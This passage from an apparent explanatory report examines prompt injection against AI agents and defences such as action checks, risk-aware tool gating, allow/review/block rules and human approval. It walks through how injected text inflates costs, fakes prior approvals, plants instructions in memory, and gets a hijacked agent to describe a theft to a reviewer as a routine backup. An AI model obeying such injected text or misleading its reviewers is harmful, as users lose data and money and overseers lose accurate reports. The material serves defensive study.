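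An attack's success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. When OpenAI tested the older GPT-5.1, human attackers succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded in 84%. In another company's test of Claude Opus 4.7, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, but 5% or 6% of attackers succeeded when they could adapt over 100 attempts. An agent that reads many messages from the same stranger should therefore use the higher figure.

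Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to make Claude Code, using Opus 5 in auto mode, run hostile code in as many as 80% of his attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that Anthropic told Rehberger the product was working as designed. The result doesn't directly contradict the zero in Trajectory Labs' test, because the model never followed malicious instructions, so this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, as Willison (2026) notes in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. But the user is harmed either way, and a developer who sets s from injection tests alone will set it too low. Willison, who had asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's figures, agrees with Rehberger that agents exposed to attackers should run in a sandbox.

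### How an attacker can distort the calculation

An attacker can influence the agent's decisions without giving it an order, because the rule depends on the agent's estimates of values, costs and risks, and text that the agent reads can change all of them. A web page could describe a paid report as the only source of a missing fact, so that buying it looks valuable. It could present a destructive command as routine maintenance, so that running it looks safe, or claim that a manager has already approved an expense.

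Suppose a mistake would cost $1,000 and asking a person costs $10, so the escalation threshold is 99%. An agent that is 80% sure should ask, since acting has an expected loss of $200. But an attacker can get the agent to act by putting a false cost in a page it reads, even if the agent applies the rule correctly. If the agent believes that waiting for an answer would cost another $290, the threshold falls to 70% and it acts. If it instead believes that a mistake would cost only $20, the threshold falls to 50% and it also acts.

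*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) measured this kind of influence on Jev, a model that writes no text and assigns a probability to each action on a fixed list. In 510 test cases, hostile content shifted the probabilities but rarely made Jev choose the attacker's action. When the attacker could see Jev's scores and adjust the text, the highest probability Jev gave that action doubled on average, but the attacker's success rate on fresh calls rose only from 1.8% to 3.5%.

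The attacks tended to succeed when Jev had only slightly preferred another action, or when the attacker controlled more of what it read. Information is also worth most when an agent only slightly prefers one action, so the agent has the most reason to read more when a small lie can change its decision. In the blender case, for example, a look-up is worth most when the agent's belief in the claim is two-thirds, the point where it switches from refusing to refunding. If its belief in a dishonest customer's claim is 65%, the customer has to raise that belief by less than two points to get a refund.

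### Keeping the attacker's words out of the gate

An automated check on an agent's actions is harder to manipulate if it relies on inputs that the attacker can't write. The check in auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but no tool outputs. If a file tells the agent to post the user's passwords to a website, that instruction never reaches the check. The check can still reject the post because the user didn't ask for it.

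Anthropic also removes the agent's own messages so the agent can't argue for a bad action, for instance by claiming the user implicitly approved it. When the company included these messages and the tool outputs, the check did worse on real cases of overreach. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

A check that ignores tool outputs can't determine where a detail came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the ID may have come from a database or the agent may have made it up. An ideal reasoner would never refuse to look at the database result, but ignoring it can be worthwhile for a check that an attacker might manipulate.

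The agent still has to read the tool's outputs, so a separate program scans each one first and adds a warning if it looks like an injection. To succeed, an attack has to get past the scan, persuade the agent, and lead to an action that looks like something the user wanted.

User messages, like tool output, are unsafe if an attacker can write them. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A check based on what the user wants would not have flagged the request, because it seemed to come from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, such as blocking the address or keeping the credentials out of reach.

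Developers can also set the amounts in the rule themselves. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) gives each tool a fixed severity from 0 to 10. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5 and changing a system's settings 9. A web page can't lower these scores by describing an action as routine. But the scores don't depend on content, so writing a false safety report scores 3, the same as writing any other file.

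### Raising the bar after an untrusted page

Once an agent has read untrusted content, each later action is more likely to be one an attacker chose. In the earlier example, a good action gains $20 and a harmful one loses $1,000. If a reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions, the system should ask the reviewer when the chance of harm is above about 0.2%.

Suppose an action normally has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, so the agent can run it without asking. The agent then reads a stranger's email, which has a 5% chance of containing an injection, and 19% of injections succeed. The chance that an attacker controls the agent is now about 1%. If a hijacked agent would use its next risky action for the attack, that action is about ten times as likely to be harmful, and the system should ask a human.

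Under a rule from Aljumaily and colleagues, a person must approve actions with a severity of 8 or more, but the threshold drops to 3 once the agent has read untrusted content. They tested the rule in a simulation behind a strict monitor, which is ordinary software that permits only the actions the user's task needs. The simulated attacker fully controlled the model and tried every attack in a fixed set.

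| Protection | Runs with an unauthorised action | Average worst severity | Approval requests per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 23.1% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Monitor, with approval for severity 8 or more | 23.1% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Monitor, with the limit lowered to 3 after untrusted content | 8.7% | 0.26 | 0.57 |

Asking only about severe actions added work and prevented nothing, because the monitor had already blocked every severe action the attacker tried. The attacks that got past the monitor were mild on the severity scale, such as a false statement in a report that the agent had permission to write. Lowering the limit only to 5 would still have missed them.

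The reviewer and her error rate are assumptions, so the figures don't predict how well real people would do. The simulated rule also depended on software tracking what the agent had read. When that tracking failed completely, the extra protection disappeared.

The tracking may have to continue after a session ends. In its account of containment, Anthropic warns that an injection saved in an agent's memory or working files will load again the next time the agent starts. To limit exposure, it describes having a second agent read the untrusted material and pass only structured facts to the first. That helps only if the first agent doesn't trust those facts more than it would trust the original material.

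### Withholding tools the agent doesn't need

Hiding dangerous tools until the agent needs them also reduces the possible harm. An agent that is only supposed to summarise an email doesn't need tools that send or delete messages. If those tools are hidden, an injection in the email can't make the agent call them.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, turned this into a method they call risk-aware causal gating. For each tool, the developer lists what the agent must already have, what the tool produces, how risky it is and what authorises its use. The software then finds the sequence of calls that reaches the goal with the lowest total of:

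cost of the calls + risk penalty × total risk of the calls

Read-only tools have a risk of 0, reversible changes 1, and irreversible actions 4. The agent sees only the tools for the next step. A risky tool stays hidden until a trusted step, such as the user confirming a payment, has authorised it.

A June 2026 test used 100 simulated tools and an artificial agent that obeyed every injected order if it could see the tool. This behavior is a worst case, so the results depend only on which tools the agent could see.

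| Tools shown to the agent | Injected orders carried out | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request | 100% | 100% |
| Those the agent could use at that point | 75% | 100% |
| Those needed for the next step, ignoring risk | 25% | 100% |
| Risk-aware gating | 0% | 100% |
| Risk-aware gating with a low risk penalty | 0% | 89% |

Choosing tools by relevance gave no protection, even though it cut the list from 100 to ten. The last row shows how gating can make an agent less useful. With a low risk penalty, on half of the tasks that needed authorisation, the software chose a short route through a dangerous tool over a longer one that would have obtained authorisation. It then withheld the dangerous tool, which left the agent stuck.

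Seven real language models gave the same result. When the software ignored risk, 25% of attacks led to a dangerous call, and with gating none did. The rate was 25% for every model because the researchers had built a dangerous shortcut into 25% of the test tasks, so it does not measure how often injections persuade a model. With gating, the models used about 17% more text per task because they sometimes needed an extra step to get authorisation.

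The protection depends on preventing hostile content from authorising actions. When the researchers let injected text mark an action as authorised, the attack success rate rose back to 25%. Gating also can't stop an attacker from misusing a tool after the user has authorised it, for example by changing what a permitted email says.

### Allow, review or block

A developer can also leave the tools visible and check each call. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (*LivePI*, 2026) tested this in May 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent running on a real virtual machine with working test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. They ran 169 attacks on each of five models. Without extra protection, between 10.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 29.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the attacks succeeded.

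The success rate depended heavily on where the hostile text appeared. Attacks through group chats always worked on all five models, while attacks by email worked 2% to 20% of the time. OpenClaw passed other chat members' messages to the model in the same format as the user's own requests, so even a better model couldn't easily tell them apart. An agent should therefore use a different s for each source, and a developer should look for channels that format other people's messages like the user's before paying for a stronger model.

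The researchers then added two layers of protection. The first checks text for phrases typical of injections before the model reads it. The second applies fixed rules to the command, the files and addresses involved, and the estimated cost, then allows the tool call, sends it to a person or blocks it. If the agent has already opened sensitive data, any tool that could send data elsewhere requires review. When several rules match, the strictest applies.

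With this protection, the success rate for GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% to 0%. On 123 ordinary tasks, the system sent eight of 899 tool calls (0.89%) to a person and blocked one (0.11%). Interruptions were therefore rare, but these figures don't show whether the agent completed its tasks as well as before.

The researchers wrote seven of the rules for resources that the attacks targeted, such as wallets and firewalls, and they tested the protection with only one model. They warn that it may not work against other attacks, and that an agent with more sensitive resources would probably need more reviews. To get the 0% figure, they also counted an attack as stopped if the system sent the call to a person, although the attack would go ahead if that person approved the call.

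### What does the person see?

Handing a decision to a person helps when she can judge something that fixed rules can't. Aljumaily and colleagues also tested their monitor with two small language models as the agent. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. All the attacks that got through came from one task, in which the agent put a false pressure reading in a report it was allowed to write. A person who checked the gauge would catch the false reading, which no rule about files or addresses would do.

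A person is much weaker as the only protection, because a hijacked agent can keep asking for approval. If the reviewer stops 90% of harmful requests and each decision is independent, an attacker who makes ten requests has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved. In the simulation without a monitor, the attacker always carried out a severe action eventually. When the reviewer never tired, the attacker still succeeded 92.6% of the time.

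A limit on approval requests helps. When the software allowed one request per run and automatically refused the rest, the attacker achieved a severe action in 17.3% of runs, compared with 37.4% when it allowed two. The limit of one also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%, because some tasks needed more than one approval.

The person can also make a bad decision if the information she sees is false or incomplete. Dziemian (2026) reports on a public contest in which attackers tried to hijack an agent without the user noticing, and succeeded against all 13 leading models tested. If a hijacked agent writes the explanation in a permission prompt, it can describe a theft as a routine backup. Some of the attacks in LivePI included a false record of earlier approvals, which an agent could pass on to a reviewer without detecting that it was false. She would then be like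 the supervisor who refuses the same valid claims as the agent because both read the same faulty order record.

Logs may not reveal the attack afterwards either. Anthropic warns that when an injection makes an agent leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

To make a useful decision, the reviewer needs information that doesn't pass through the agent. Software outside the agent can show her the exact command, the real destination and the untrusted sources the agent has read. For a payment, she can check the account number against the company's own records or call the supplier on a number she already has. This takes longer than reading a summary, which is another reason to send her few requests.

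When no trusted source can confirm that an action is authorised, Iyer and Babu's software keeps the dangerous tool hidden and asks the user to step in. An agent that relied on its own estimate might go ahead because it had read a message saying that the user had already agreed.
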